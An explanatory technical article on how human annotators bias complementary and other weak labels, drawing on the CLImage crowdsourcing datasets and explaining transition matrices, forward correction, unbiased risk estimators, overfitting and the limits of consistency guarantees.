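# Bias in human weak labels, and whether methods that model the bias still overfit to it

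## What are weak labels, and what does it mean for them to be biased?

A weak label is information about an item's class that is incomplete, indirect or unreliable, but cheaper to obtain than the class itself. In classification, a program learns from examples, such as photographs, to sort new items into a fixed list of classes. In ordinary supervised learning, someone has to give every training example its true label, the class it really belongs to. This is slow and expensive when there are millions of examples or when only an expert can tell the classes apart. Weakly supervised learning uses cheaper information instead. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) divides the field by whether the supervision is incomplete (only some items have labels), inexact (the labels are vaguer than desired) or inaccurate (some labels are wrong).

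When several weak labels would be correct, people are more likely to give some than others. This is called label bias. For example, an annotator asked to name something that a photograph of an airplane does not show may well think of a cat before an automobile, though both answers are correct. Some learning algorithms, known as matrix-informed methods, take a table of these probabilities as input and use it to correct for the bias. Experiments on labels from real annotators suggest that the correction does not always work, even when the table is accurate.

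### Complementary labels and their relatives

*Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) proposed training classifiers using only complementary labels, each of which names a class the item does not belong to, such as "not an airplane". These labels are meant to save effort, since choosing the right class from a long list takes time, while almost any class on the list will do as a wrong one. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (Mai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tomato, which an annotator can label "not an animal" without deciding whether it is a vegetable or a fruit. Ishida and colleagues also described an even quicker procedure, in which a computer picks a class at random and the annotator answers yes or no to whether the item belongs to it. A "yes" gives a true label, and a "no" gives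 a complementary one.

Complementary labels take annotators less effort than true labels but give the learner less information. With two classes nothing is lost, since "not class 1" means class 2, but with ten classes a complementary label still leaves nine candidates. A true label for one of ten equally common classes carries about 3.3 bits of information, while a complementary label picked evenly from the nine wrong classes carries about 0.15. Ishida and colleagues saw the effect when they trained simple linear classifiers on handwritten digits, using 500 sampled training images of each digit and one randomly chosen complementary label per image. Accuracy was about 95% with three digits and between 56% and 59% with all ten.

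Partial labels and noisy labels are two other, closely related kinds of weak label. A partial label is a set of candidate classes that contains the true one. For *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (2025), paid workers created such sets by ticking one or more classes for each photograph, but some sets missed the true class. A noisy label is a single class, which may be wrong.

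These types overlap. A complementary label is a partial label whose candidates are all the classes but one. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) point out in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* that noisy labels become complementary labels when every one of them is wrong. They trained an ordinary network on digits with such labels, as if the labels were true, and it scored 0.5% on test images, where blind guessing would score 10%. The network learned to avoid the true class because no image was ever labeled with it, so its outputs still carried information about which class was true. An algorithm for complementary labels has to use this information to predict the true class instead of avoiding it.

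### The transition matrix

An algorithm needs an assumption about how annotators choose which class to name in order to get from "not a cat" back to "airplane". *libcll* (2024), a software toolkit for complementary labels, includes 14 algorithms and four assumptions about how the labels arise. Researchers usually write such an assumption as a transition matrix T, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each weak label. The entry T[j,k] is the chance that an item of true class j receives weak label k. Each row adds up to 1 because every item receives some label. For complementary labels, the diagonal entry T[j,j] is the chance of a false statement, such as "not a cat" on a picture of a cat, and is zero if annotators make no mistakes.

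In the simplest matrix, the uniform one, each of the K − 1 wrong classes has the same chance, 1/(K − 1), of becoming the label, where K is the number of classes. Ishida and colleagues built their method on this assumption. It suits their yes/no procedure well because the computer chooses the class at random, so correct "no" answers are spread evenly over the wrong classes. If the annotator chooses the class instead, the labels may be spread unevenly. In *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017) observed that someone labelling a handwritten 3 is more likely to call it "not 1" than "not 8", because a 3 looks much more like an 8. They therefore allowed the off-diagonal entries to differ.

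For example, suppose there are four classes, two vehicles and two animals, and the annotators behave as follows.

| True class | "not airplane" | "not automobile" | "not cat" | "not bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| automobile | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| cat | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| bird | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The numbers in this matrix are invented. The top row describes photographs of airplanes. Of every hundred, about 50 receive the label "not cat", 30 receive "not bird", 20 receive "not automobile" and none receives "not airplane". In the bottom row, half of the bird photographs receive "not airplane" and only a fifth receive "not cat". *CLImage* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in labels from human annotators, who tended to choose an animal label for a vehicle and a vehicle label for an animal. The uniform matrix for the same classes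 has 0 down the diagonal and 1/3 in each of the other twelve cells.

The difference matters because a learner has to infer the class from the label, which means reading the table by columns. Suppose the four classes are equally common and a photograph is labeled "not cat". Under the uniform matrix, the photograph is equally likely to show an airplane, an automobile or a bird. Under the biased matrix, the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, respectively. A learner that wrongly assumes uniform labels will therefore infer the wrong probabilities, even though the label is correct.

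Simply counting the labels would not reveal the bias either. Across all four classes, "not airplane" makes up 27.5% of the labels, "not automobile" 22.5%, and the remaining two 25% each. The totals are nearly even because the strong preferences in the separate rows largely cancel out. Detecting the bias requires knowing the true class of at least some items.

### Bias, noise and instance dependence

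Real labels can depart from the uniform ideal in three ways, which discussions of "bad labels" often conflate. One is bias, which means that the matrix's off-diagonal entries are unequal. Bias involves no error, and every label that the four-class matrix produces is true. An annotator who always answers "not cat" for an airplane is as truthful as one who picks evenly among the three wrong classes.

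Labels are noisy when the matrix has nonzero entries on its diagonal, which means that some labels are false. Suppose the annotators sometimes misread the instructions, and the row for cats changes from (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0.2) to (0.38, 0.38, 0.04, 0.2). Now 4% of the cat photographs carry the false label "not cat". Labels can also be noisy without being biased. If an annotator clicks at random without looking at the picture, every cell of the matrix is 1/4, so no permissible label is more likely than another, but a quarter of the labels are false. Wang and colleagues note that researchers often use "biased" more loosely, for any matrix other than the noiseless uniform one, so the term also covers some noise. The narrower sense is more useful for finding out whether bias or noise causes the harm.

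For noisy labels, the diagonal has the opposite meaning. The label is supposed to be the true class, so T[j,j] is the probability that it is right, and a perfect annotator has 1 in every diagonal cell. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) describes the standard cases. In symmetric noise, a label is wrong with a fixed probability δ, and each of the K − 1 wrong classes is equally likely, with probability δ/(K − 1). In class-conditional noise, the probabilities can vary by class, so annotators might mistake cats for dogs more often than airplanes for dogs, but the same matrix still applies to every item.

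That last condition fails when labels are instance-dependent, meaning that the chances of each label vary from image to image within a class. Islam and colleagues illustrate this with deliberately degraded images. As the contrast of one image drops, a dog's fur, snout and ears disappear and it starts to look like a black cat. As speckles fill the open top of a handwritten 4, it starts to look like a 9. A dog in good light would not be confused with a cat in this way, although it belongs to the same class as the dog in the dark. To account for this variation, we can let the matrix depend on the item x and write T(x) in place of T. This is hard to use because it requires a separate matrix for every item.

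Instance dependence can arise with complementary labels too, even when annotators make no mistakes. Suppose half of the airplane photographs show a distant silhouette that could pass for a bird, and the other half show large airliners on a runway. Annotators would be less likely to label the silhouettes "not bird", so the row for those photographs might be (0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.1), while the row for the airliners might be (0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5). These rows average to (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which is the airplane row of the example matrix. That row is therefore correct for airplanes on average but wrong for every individual photograph.

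### Overfitting on weak labels

A neural network learns by going through its training set many times, adjusting its internal numbers a little after each small batch of examples. After each complete pass, called an epoch, we can measure how well the network fits the weak labels in the training set and how often it predicts the true class of new pictures. At first, both improve. The network is overfitting to the weak labels when its fit to them keeps improving while its accuracy on true labels falls.

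The two measures can differ because much of the information in a weak label is accidental. For example, two nearly identical photographs of an airplane might have the labels "not cat" and "not automobile" only because of what an annotator happened to think of. A network with enough capacity can still learn to reproduce this difference by memorizing the label of each photograph, but what it memorizes does not help it classify new photographs and may hurt.

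Baygorrea and Gomes tracked a small network epoch by epoch as it learned handwritten digits from labels that were partly wrong. As the network reproduced more of the wrong labels in its training set, its predictions on those images depended more and more on which wrong label each image had. That dependence stayed near zero on new images with freshly drawn wrong labels, so the memorisation did not carry over. Long training also reduced accuracy. When training stopped while the predictions were still only moderately confident, accuracy on true labels was on average 16.3 percentage points higher than at the last epoch or at the point where the fit to the training labels had almost stopped improving, whichever was better. The errors were artificial and the images easy, and Baygorrea and Gomes limit their conclusions to such conditions. Still, earlier work also found that networks tend to learn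 the general pattern first and the quirks of individual examples later.

The order makes early stopping a possible remedy. One sets aside some examples as a validation set, scores the model on them after every epoch, and keeps the version with the best score instead of the last one. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained each of their models for 300 epochs and used a tenth of the data, with true labels, to pick the best epoch. The harm from overfitting can then be measured by the overfitting gap, which is accuracy with early stopping minus accuracy at the last epoch. If a model scores 60% on test images at its best epoch and 48% at the last, the gap is 12 percentage points.

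A small gap does not mean that a method is good, because a model that performs badly throughout training has a gap of zero. The gap can even be slightly negative, because the epoch with the best validation performance may not have the best test performance. This form of early stopping also requires true labels for the validation set, and people use weak labels to avoid collecting true ones.

### Should knowledge of the bias not be enough?

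In theory, a matrix-informed method with the right transition matrix should be immune to bias, because the matrix describes the distortion and the algorithm can undo it. Yu and colleagues studied forward correction, which passes the model's class probabilities through the matrix before comparing them with the weak label. They proved that if the matrix is correct and invertible, the classifier with the lowest expected corrected loss is also the best classifier one could learn from true labels, and that the method converges on it with enough data. Invertible means, roughly, that different mixtures of true classes always produce different mixtures of weak labels, which is true of the four-class matrix.

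Researchers working on noisy labels long held a similar view and blamed the poor results of such methods on errors in the matrix. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* by supplying the exact matrix. Accuracy peaked early and then fell until the corrected network did no better than one trained without correction. Wang and colleagues concluded that bias in complementary labels from human annotators can trigger overfitting even in algorithms designed to use that bias.

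The theorem and the experiments are compatible. The theorem describes what happens as the data grow without limit, while a real network is trained on a finite set of pictures, often with a single label for each. Because the guarantee holds only in the limit, we cannot use it to predict how large the overfitting gap will be on a given set of human labels, or how much of the gap comes from the bias and how much from the accompanying noise.

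## How do people's habits make the labels uneven?

The best evidence on how people choose complementary labels comes from CLImage, four datasets that Wang and colleagues gathered on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. The photographs came from older collections that already had reliable true labels, so the researchers could check every weak label against the true one and fill in the transition matrix by counting.

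### Collecting the labels

Two of the datasets use photographs from CIFAR, a standard collection of very small images. One has ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, and the other has twenty broader groups, such as fish, people and household furniture. The remaining two datasets use ten and twenty classes drawn at random from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class collection of more complex pictures. Wang and colleagues first tried to use 100 CIFAR classes, but gave up when early tests showed that existing algorithms could not learn a meaningful classifier for so many classes, even from uniform labels without errors.

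Each worker saw a photograph with four class names and had to pick one that did not apply. A computer drew the four names at random from the full list, so the true class was sometimes among them. Three workers labeled each photograph, each with a new draw of names. Each task of ten photographs paid three cents, so 150,000 labels for 50,000 CIFAR photographs cost about $450 in worker payments. The researchers enlarged the images to 200 by 200 pixels to make the job easier. Workers also saw four to six example pictures for each of the twenty broader CIFAR groups, according to Lin (2023), *Reduction from Complementary-Label Learning to Probability Estimates*, a thesis on the same project.

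Because the four options are drawn at random, a clearly uneven transition matrix must come from the way people chose or the way the website displayed the options. Suppose a worker sees a photograph of an airplane and has to pick a class it doesn't show. With ten classes in total, "cat" is among the four options in 40% of draws. In a third of those draws "airplane" is there too, which leaves three correct answers, and in the rest all four options are correct. A worker who picks evenly among the correct answers will therefore choose "cat" with probability 0.4 × (1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4), which is 1/9. The same is true of the other eight wrong classes, so the matrix would be uniform on average if everyone picked this way.

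The procedure also limits how uneven the labels can become. With ten classes, even a worker who picks "cat" at every opportunity can do so for only 40% of photographs, and with twenty classes, only 20%. If workers could name any wrong class, the same preferences could produce a much more uneven matrix.

### How often the workers were wrong

The table compares the error rates that Wang and colleagues measured with the rate for someone who clicks at random. A random clicker makes an error only if the true class is among the four options, which has probability 4/K with K classes, and the click lands on it, which has probability 1/4, so the random error rate is 1/K. The last column divides the measured error rate by 4/K to give the error rate when the true class is among the options.

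| Dataset | Error rate | Error rate of random clicking | Error rate when the true class was an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 10 classes | 3.93% | 10% | 10% |
| CIFAR, 20 classes | 2.80% | 5% | 14% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 5.19% | 10% | 13% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 3.21% | 5% | 16% |

When the true class came up, workers wrongly picked it more often with twenty classes than with ten. They still made fewer errors overall with twenty, because the true class came up half as often. Random clicking would score 25% in the last column for every dataset. Compared with random clicking, workers made 61% fewer errors on the ten CIFAR classes but only 44% fewer on the twenty. Wang and colleagues note that workers who named the true class of CIFAR photographs beat random clicking by a wider margin, 78%, though Lin warns that the two projects used different procedures.

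The error rate also limits how many of the labels could have come from careless work. If every error in the ten-class CIFAR dataset came from people who clicked without looking, such clicks would make up about 39% of the labels (3.93% divided by 10%). The true share must be lower, because some errors are surely honest mistakes about blurry pictures. Random clicks affect label bias as well as noise, because they spread evenly over the classes and dilute the other workers' preferences. The workers who did look may therefore have chosen more unevenly than the published averages suggest.

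### Which wrong answers they preferred

On the ten CIFAR classes, workers chose "airplane" and "automobile" more often than the other names. On the ten ImageNet classes, they preferred "pizza" and "torch" and tended to avoid "cardigan" and "alp". With twenty ImageNet classes, the favorites were "iPod" and "tractor", while "bannister", "snorkel" and "gazelle" were less popular. Among the broader CIFAR groups, workers favored several, including "fish", "flowers", "people" and "trees".

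Wang and colleagues found that these preferences were stable, with similar label frequencies across three independent trials of the procedure. The error rates for the ten CIFAR classes were also nearly identical, at 3.98%, 3.88% and 3.93%. Chance variation would not repeat like this across 50,000 photographs, so the frequencies reflect something lasting about the workers or the task.

The workers' choices also depended on what the photograph showed. On the ten CIFAR classes, they tended to choose animal labels for photographs of vehicles and vehicle labels for animals, as in the invented four-class matrix. Wang and colleagues found that the bias depended on the true class in the other three datasets too.

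Part of the overall preference for "airplane" and "automobile" may be a side effect of this habit. The dataset has ten equally common classes, six of animals and four of vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship and truck). Suppose every worker named something from the other category whenever the four options allowed it. Nearly all the labels for animal photographs, which make up 60% of the total, would be spread over four vehicle names, and those for vehicle photographs over six animal names. Each vehicle name would make up about 14% of all labels and each animal name about 7%, even though no worker preferred vehicles.

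This would make the most common label about 1.9 times as frequent as the least common. Mai and colleagues report an imbalance ratio of about 1.56 for the real labels, and that term usually refers to the same comparison. A somewhat weaker version of the habit could therefore produce an imbalance of that size. But it could not explain why workers favored "airplane" and "automobile", since "ship" and "truck" should have gained just as much.

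### Possible causes

Yu and colleagues proposed two causes, familiarity and visual dissimilarity, before anyone had published a dataset of complementary labels from people. Familiarity would make an annotator who knows monkeys better than prairie dogs more likely to answer "monkey" when asked what a photograph of a meerkat does not show. They illustrated visual dissimilarity with the handwritten 3. They gave reasons for both causes but did not measure either.

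Familiarity and dissimilarity should produce different patterns in a transition matrix. Familiarity makes the same few names popular whatever the picture shows, which raises whole columns, while dissimilarity makes different names popular for different pictures, which changes the rows in different ways. The CLImage matrices contain both patterns, so both explanations are plausible. But the matrices don't establish the causes, because nobody measured how well the workers knew each class or how different the classes looked to them, and the side effect described above can raise a column even without familiarity.

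The ImageNet names show how hard it is to separate the causes. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers preferred "pizza" to "cardigan" because a pizza is easier to recognize. But pizza is also the only food on the list, while cardigan shares the list with another garment, kimono, so dissimilarity might explain the preference just as well. Dissimilarity is a less convincing explanation for "alp", since nothing else on the list looks like a mountain. The unfamiliar word seems a likelier reason in that case.

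For the twenty broader CIFAR groups, Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators favor short, concrete names. "Fish" is quicker to read and understand than "large omnivores and herbivores". But Lin noticed that the favored names in the ten-class dataset, "airplane" and "automobile", are longer than the other eight, so length alone can't be the general rule. Ease of understanding might be, but the researchers inferred it from the popular names and did not measure it separately.

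Option order is another possible cause, because "airplane" and "automobile" are also the first two names in CIFAR's standard list. If the four options always appeared in list order, a worker who always clicked the top one would choose "airplane" for 40% of photographs and "automobile" for 27%. If only one worker in ten did this and the others chose evenly, "airplane" would rise from 10% to 13% of all labels. If the website shuffled the options, the same habit would add errors without favoring any class. Wang and colleagues describe how they drew the four options but not how they arranged them on the screen, so option order remains a possible explanation for CIFAR.

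This explanation works less well for the ImageNet pictures. "Pizza" and "torch" come late in the list of ten, both in the dataset's own numbering and in alphabetical order, so a habit of clicking the top option would have led people to choose them less often. A habit of clicking the bottom option could have led people to choose them more often, but it would have had the opposite effect on "airplane" and "automobile". No single preference for a position fits both datasets. In their later collection, Mai and colleagues used a computer program to do the labeling and avoided the problem by shuffling the options for every image.

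Finally, workers may be saving effort. At three cents for ten pictures, it makes sense to click the first option that is obviously wrong. This would also explain why familiar and very different classes are popular, since people can rule those out fastest. The idea is plausible but untested here. Response times could test it, since workers who are saving effort should pick popular labels faster than rare ones.

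A comparison with a machine suggests that labels can be biased even when the labeler has no reason to save effort. Mai and colleagues describe a dataset for which LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, chose among four random options by the same procedure as people. It made far fewer errors than people on the ten CIFAR classes (0.24% against 3.93%), but its labels were more uneven, with an imbalance ratio of 3.26 against 1.56. Mai and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to choose "safe" or common negative labels. The causes of bias may differ between LLaVA and people, but the comparison shows that more accurate labels can also be more biased.

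### Similar habits in other labeling tasks

The evidence for some of these habits is firmer in other kinds of annotation, because researchers varied the conditions or recorded information about the annotators. The clearest results are about defaults, which are answers already on the screen when the annotator starts.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations in subjective tasks. Some saw suggestions from a large language model and were free to reject them, but they accepted so many that the distribution of labels moved towards the model's own. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster. This counts against the simplest least-effort explanation, that people accept suggestions to save time, although they may still have saved themselves some thinking.

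*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied a more objective task, in which people checked emissions tables that an AI system had annotated. They had a weak tendency to report too few errors, which reduced their workload. The quality of the first three examples had no effect on how they treated the next seven, so they do not seem to have formed a lasting opinion of the system as they worked.

Annotators who already had a more favorable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected, and those who liked AI less were more accurate overall. More than half of the annotators skipped the attitude survey, so those who answered may not be typical. Still, the result indicates that two people can label the same item differently for reasons unrelated to the item. Experience can have a similar effect. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), experts who compared pairs of answers chose the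 neutral option more often than crowd workers did.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites work from 1987 on how survey respondents may favor the first or the last option, depending on the task. In its own experiments, language models' judgments also shifted somewhat when the researchers swapped the order of two descriptions. The paper recommends randomizing the order and checking whether the answers change, which would settle the question about "airplane" and "automobile".

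The order of the items can also affect the labels. While rating how subjective texts were for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that they gave lower scores after a run of very subjective texts. This is one person's impression, but earlier studies reported similar effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and offensive language. CLImage workers also saw ten pictures in a row in each task, so someone who had just answered "not airplane" three times might pick it again out of habit, or avoid it for variety.

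The transition matrix could barely show this kind of effect. If the pictures come in random order, the influence of the previous picture tends to average out within each class, even though it still affects which label a particular photograph receives. Averaging can also hide differences between annotators. If half the workers always prefer "not cat" for an airplane and the other half always prefer "not bird", the airplane row will show two moderately popular labels, and it will change if the next batch of workers has a different mix.

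## How does an algorithm use knowledge of the bias?

An algorithm can apply the transition matrix to the model's predictions, as forward correction does, or apply the inverse matrix to the losses, as the unbiased risk estimator does. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) called the counterparts of these methods for noisy labels forward and backward correction. Both methods require the matrix, which usually has to be estimated.

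In ordinary training, a classifier turns each photograph into a list of probabilities p, one per class. The cross-entropy loss on that photograph is −log p at the true label, using the natural logarithm. It is zero if the true class received probability 1 and grows as that probability shrinks. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. With complementary labels, the true label isn't given, so the loss has to change.

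### Forward correction

Suppose a network assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.1 for airplane, 0.1 for automobile, 0.6 for cat and 0.2 for bird. If these probabilities are right, we can use the four-class matrix to calculate how likely each weak label is. Annotators never say "not airplane" of an airplane, but they say it of 20% of automobiles, 40% of cats and 50% of birds. The chance of "not airplane" is therefore 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.36.

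The same sum down the other three columns gives 0.32 for "not automobile", 0.12 for "not cat" and 0.20 for "not bird". In matrix notation, p = (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2) becomes q = Tᵀp = (0.36, 0.32, 0.12, 0.20), where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns swapped. The loss is the negative log of q's entry for the label the annotator gave. It is −log 0.36, or 1.02, for "not airplane", and 2.12 for "not cat", which is an unlikely label given a 60% chance of a cat.

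The matrix also determines how training changes the network. Yu and colleagues show in a proof that, when the observed label is k, the slope of the loss with respect to the score for class j is p[j] − T[j,k]p[j]/q[k]. By Bayes' rule, the second term is the probability of class j given both the network's prediction and the label. Training therefore moves p[j] towards this probability.

In the example, the label "not airplane" changes the probabilities from (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2) to about (0, 0.06, 0.67, 0.28). With the uniform matrix, they would become (0, 0.11, 0.67, 0.22), because ruling out airplane makes every other class likelier. But these annotators seldom say "not airplane" of an automobile, so the label is also mild evidence against automobile, and its probability falls.

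Forward correction can handle label noise in the same way. With the earlier noisy version of the cat row, a "not cat" label lowers the probability of cat from 0.6 to about 0.17 instead of zero, because the correction accounts for possible annotator mistakes.

We can do this in a neural network by adding one layer of fixed numbers, which multiplies the class probabilities by Tᵀ during training. To classify a new photograph, we leave that layer out and choose the class with the highest p. Yu and colleagues point out that the computation never requires inverting the matrix.

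### The unbiased risk estimator

The second design leaves the predictions unchanged and replaces the true loss with one that we can calculate from the weak label and that equals the true loss on average. The average loss over all possible items is called the risk, and an estimate is unbiased if it is right on average. "Unbiased" in this sense is unrelated to label bias, and such an estimator can work with very uneven labels.

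With uniform labels the formula is simple. Let ℓ(j) be the loss the network would suffer if class j were the true one. For a photograph with complementary label k, the replacement loss is

ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(K) − (K − 1)ℓ(k).

If the same photograph received a new complementary label many times, each of the K − 1 wrong classes would come up equally often, so the subtracted term would average out to the sum of the losses on all the wrong classes. Subtracting that from the sum of the losses on all classes leaves only the loss on the true class, so the method works without anyone having to know which class is the true one.

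For uneven labels, the weights come from the inverse matrix T⁻¹, which undoes multiplication by T. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (Chou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula, in which row k of T⁻¹ contains the weights for label k. The table applies this formula to the four-class matrix and the same prediction as before, whose losses on the four classes are 2.30, 2.30, 0.51 and 1.61.

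| Weak label | Weight on airplane loss | Weight on automobile loss | Weight on cat loss | Weight on bird loss | Replacement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not airplane" | −1.61 | 1.28 | −0.78 | 2.11 | 2.23 |
| "not automobile" | 1.72 | −2.06 | 2.56 | −1.22 | −1.43 |
| "not cat" | 1.44 | −0.11 | −1.89 | 1.56 | 4.61 |
| "not bird" | −0.22 | 1.56 | 1.44 | −1.78 | 0.95 |

If the photograph shows a cat, annotators say "not airplane" 40% of the time, "not automobile" 40% and "not bird" 20%. The average replacement loss is 0.4 × 2.23 − 0.4 × 1.43 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51, which equals the loss on the true label. If the photograph shows a bird, the same calculation with the bird row gives 1.61, which is also the loss on the true label. This works for every class because the replacement losses are T⁻¹ times the original losses, and averaging them over the labels for each class multiplies them by T,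 which gives back the original losses.

The matrix has to match the bias in the labels. Using the uniform formula on these biased labels would give an average of 0.23 for the cat photograph, less than half the true loss.

In 2017 Ishida and colleagues proved the result for uniform labels, but only for certain losses, which excluded cross-entropy, the usual choice for neural networks. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2019) removed this restriction with the uniform formula above, which also lets researchers estimate a model's error rate from complementary labels alone.

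The loss in forward correction does not estimate the error, although its average is lowest at the right probabilities. For the cat photograph, the loss averages 1.19 over the possible labels, and even a network that was certain of "cat" would only reduce it to 1.05. That remaining loss comes from the annotators' choices, since no network can predict which of three true statements a person will make.

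A loss that is right on average can still vary widely between examples. In the table, two photographs of the same cat with the same prediction can have losses of 2.23 and −1.43, depending on which label the annotator happened to give. The spread tends to grow with the number of classes. With uniform labels, the loss on the complementary label has a total weight of −8 for ten classes and −98 for a hundred. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* notes that the weights in backward correction can differ by orders of magnitude, which makes learning harder, whereas forward correction always produces ordinary probabilities.

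Strong habits can make this worse. Suppose annotators nearly always name an animal when they see a vehicle, so that the airplane row is (0, 0.02, 0.5, 0.48) and the automobile row is (0.02, 0, 0.5, 0.48). The rows are almost identical, so only the rare labels that name the other vehicle distinguish the two classes. To recover the true losses, the estimator has to magnify those rare labels. Its replacement losses for "not airplane" and "not automobile" will differ by 50 times as much as the true losses for airplane and automobile.

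Chou and colleagues compared the designs on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with uniform labels. A deep network trained with the plain unbiased estimator reached 10.9% accuracy, about the same as guessing. The same kind of network reached 50.6% with forward correction and 37.4% with a repaired version of the estimator, which reverses the training step when the estimated loss becomes too low. The labels fitted the uniform assumption exactly, so a wrong matrix cannot explain the poor results. Chou and colleagues attribute them to the large spread in the training signal, which can also drive the estimated risk below zero.

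### What the consistency theorem guarantees

The guarantee mentioned earlier, that forward correction approaches the best possible classifier as the data grow, is known as consistency. Yu and colleagues proved it under four main conditions:

- The weak labels depend only on the true class, so that one matrix applies to every item.
- The algorithm has the correct matrix.
- The matrix is invertible.
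- The data are unlimited, and training finds the classifier with the lowest average loss.

The proof also assumes that the loss has its minimum at the true probabilities, as cross-entropy does, and that the model is flexible enough to represent them.

The proof starts with a property of cross-entropy. If 40% of the photographs that look a certain way carry one label and 60% carry another, the prediction with the lowest average loss gives those labels probabilities of 40% and 60%. Forward correction compares q with the weak labels, so with unlimited data q will match the true probability of each weak label for every kind of photograph.

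Under the first two conditions, those chances are Tᵀ times the true class probabilities. But q is also Tᵀp by construction, so the network's class probabilities, p, and the true ones give the same result when multiplied by Tᵀ. If T is invertible, only one list of probabilities can give that result, so the two must be identical. The class with the highest p is then the best possible answer.

Yu and colleagues bound how far the learned classifier's average weak-label loss can be from the minimum when the number of examples is finite. The bound depends on how flexible the model is and on how many examples carry each weak label, so it is loose if some labels are rare. When the labels are evenly distributed, it scales as K√K/√n, where K is the number of classes and n is the number of examples. Four times as much data therefore halves the bound, and going from 10 classes to 100 would take a thousand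 times as much data to keep it the same.

This limit is weaker than a guarantee of accuracy because it applies to the loss on weak labels, where a small error can correspond to a large error about the true class. For example, given the two nearly identical vehicle rows above, a network that was certain an airplane was an automobile would be off by only two percentage points in its weak-label probabilities. The limit also requires a loss with a maximum value, which cross-entropy does not have, although Yu and colleagues refer to techniques that could extend the result.

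Some of the conditions matter less than others in practice. Yu and colleagues tested invertibility by drawing labels for handwritten digits from a matrix they describe as non-invertible. Accuracy was 98.65%, compared with 98.63% with an invertible matrix. A likely reason is that most digits are unambiguous. Invertibility is needed to tell every mixture of classes apart, but recognizing a clear 3 only requires that no mixture of other digits would receive the same labels.

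An incorrect matrix does more damage. In one experiment, *libcll* mixed random labels into strongly biased ones but still gave the algorithms the matrix for the original labels. Forward correction scored 80.0% on CIFAR-10 with no random labels, 75.2% when a tenth of the labels were random and 52.7% when half were. Part of the drop must come from the random labels, which contain no information, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the wrong matrix.

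### Losses that ignore the matrix

Other methods don't use the matrix. Chou and colleagues start by observing that a complementary label exposes a mistake only when the network predicts the class the label rules out. If labels are uniform, each wrong prediction has a 1 in K − 1 chance of being exposed, whichever wrong class the network predicts. The true error rate is therefore K − 1 times the rate of exposed mistakes, so reducing one reduces the other.

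Counting mistakes gives a network no smooth slope to follow, so Chou and colleagues replace the count with a function that rises with the probability of the ruled-out class. They call such functions surrogate complementary losses. For a complementary label k, two of them are

−log(1 − p[k]) and exp(p[k]).

In the running example, the first formula gives 0.11 for "not airplane" and 0.92 for "not cat". Both losses push down the probability of the class the annotator named. They lack the large positive and negative weights of the unbiased estimator, so the training signal varies much less from label to label. On CIFAR-10 with uniform labels, the two losses reached 47.1% and 49.2%, close to the result for forward correction.

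The two methods are close because they are mathematically the same when the matrix is uniform. The chance of label k is then q[k] = (1 − p[k])/(K − 1), so forward correction's loss is the other method's loss, −log(1 − p[k]), plus a constant that has no effect on training. A loss that "ignores" the matrix can therefore amount to assuming a uniform one. The equivalence also shows that small differences in published results may not come from the methods themselves. On handwritten digits, Chou and colleagues report 89.7% for forward correction and 94.7% for the equivalent method with the same small neural network, a gap that must come from tuning, chance or details of the code.

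Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Discriminative Complementary-Label Learning with Weighted Loss*, also avoid the matrix, on the grounds that assumptions about how annotators choose may not hold in real tasks. They treat 1 − p as the prediction of the complementary label, rescale it so that it adds up to 1, and apply an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy. They then multiply the loss for each class k by 1 + w[k], where

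w[k] = (1 − p[k]) / ((1 − p[1]) + … + (1 − p[K])).

The weight is largest for classes to which the network already assigns a low probability. In the running example it is 0.30 for airplane and 0.13 for cat, so "not airplane" counts for more than it otherwise would. Gao and Zhang intend this to widen the gap between the leading class and the rest as training proceeds. The network's early predictions therefore also affect how much later labels count.

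These methods have weaker guarantees. *Consistent Complementary-Label Learning via Order-Preserving Losses* points out that Chou and colleagues did not prove consistency for their losses, and that Gao and Zhang's theory places a strong restriction on the loss.

Biased labels are a practical problem because they expose some mistakes far more often than others. In the four-class matrix, 40% of the labels contradict a network that calls a cat an airplane, but only 20% contradict one that calls it a bird. If the labels contain no errors, a perfect classifier still has the lowest possible loss, because no label contradicts it. But confusing classes that annotators seldom rule out adds very little to an imperfect classifier's loss.

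*libcll* measured the effect with artificial labels at two levels of bias. For each true class, it split the nine wrong classes into three groups of three. In the milder setting, the groups received 45%, 30% and 25% of the labels. In the stronger setting, they received 75%, 24% and 1%, so each class in the last group appeared on about one in 300 photographs of the true class.

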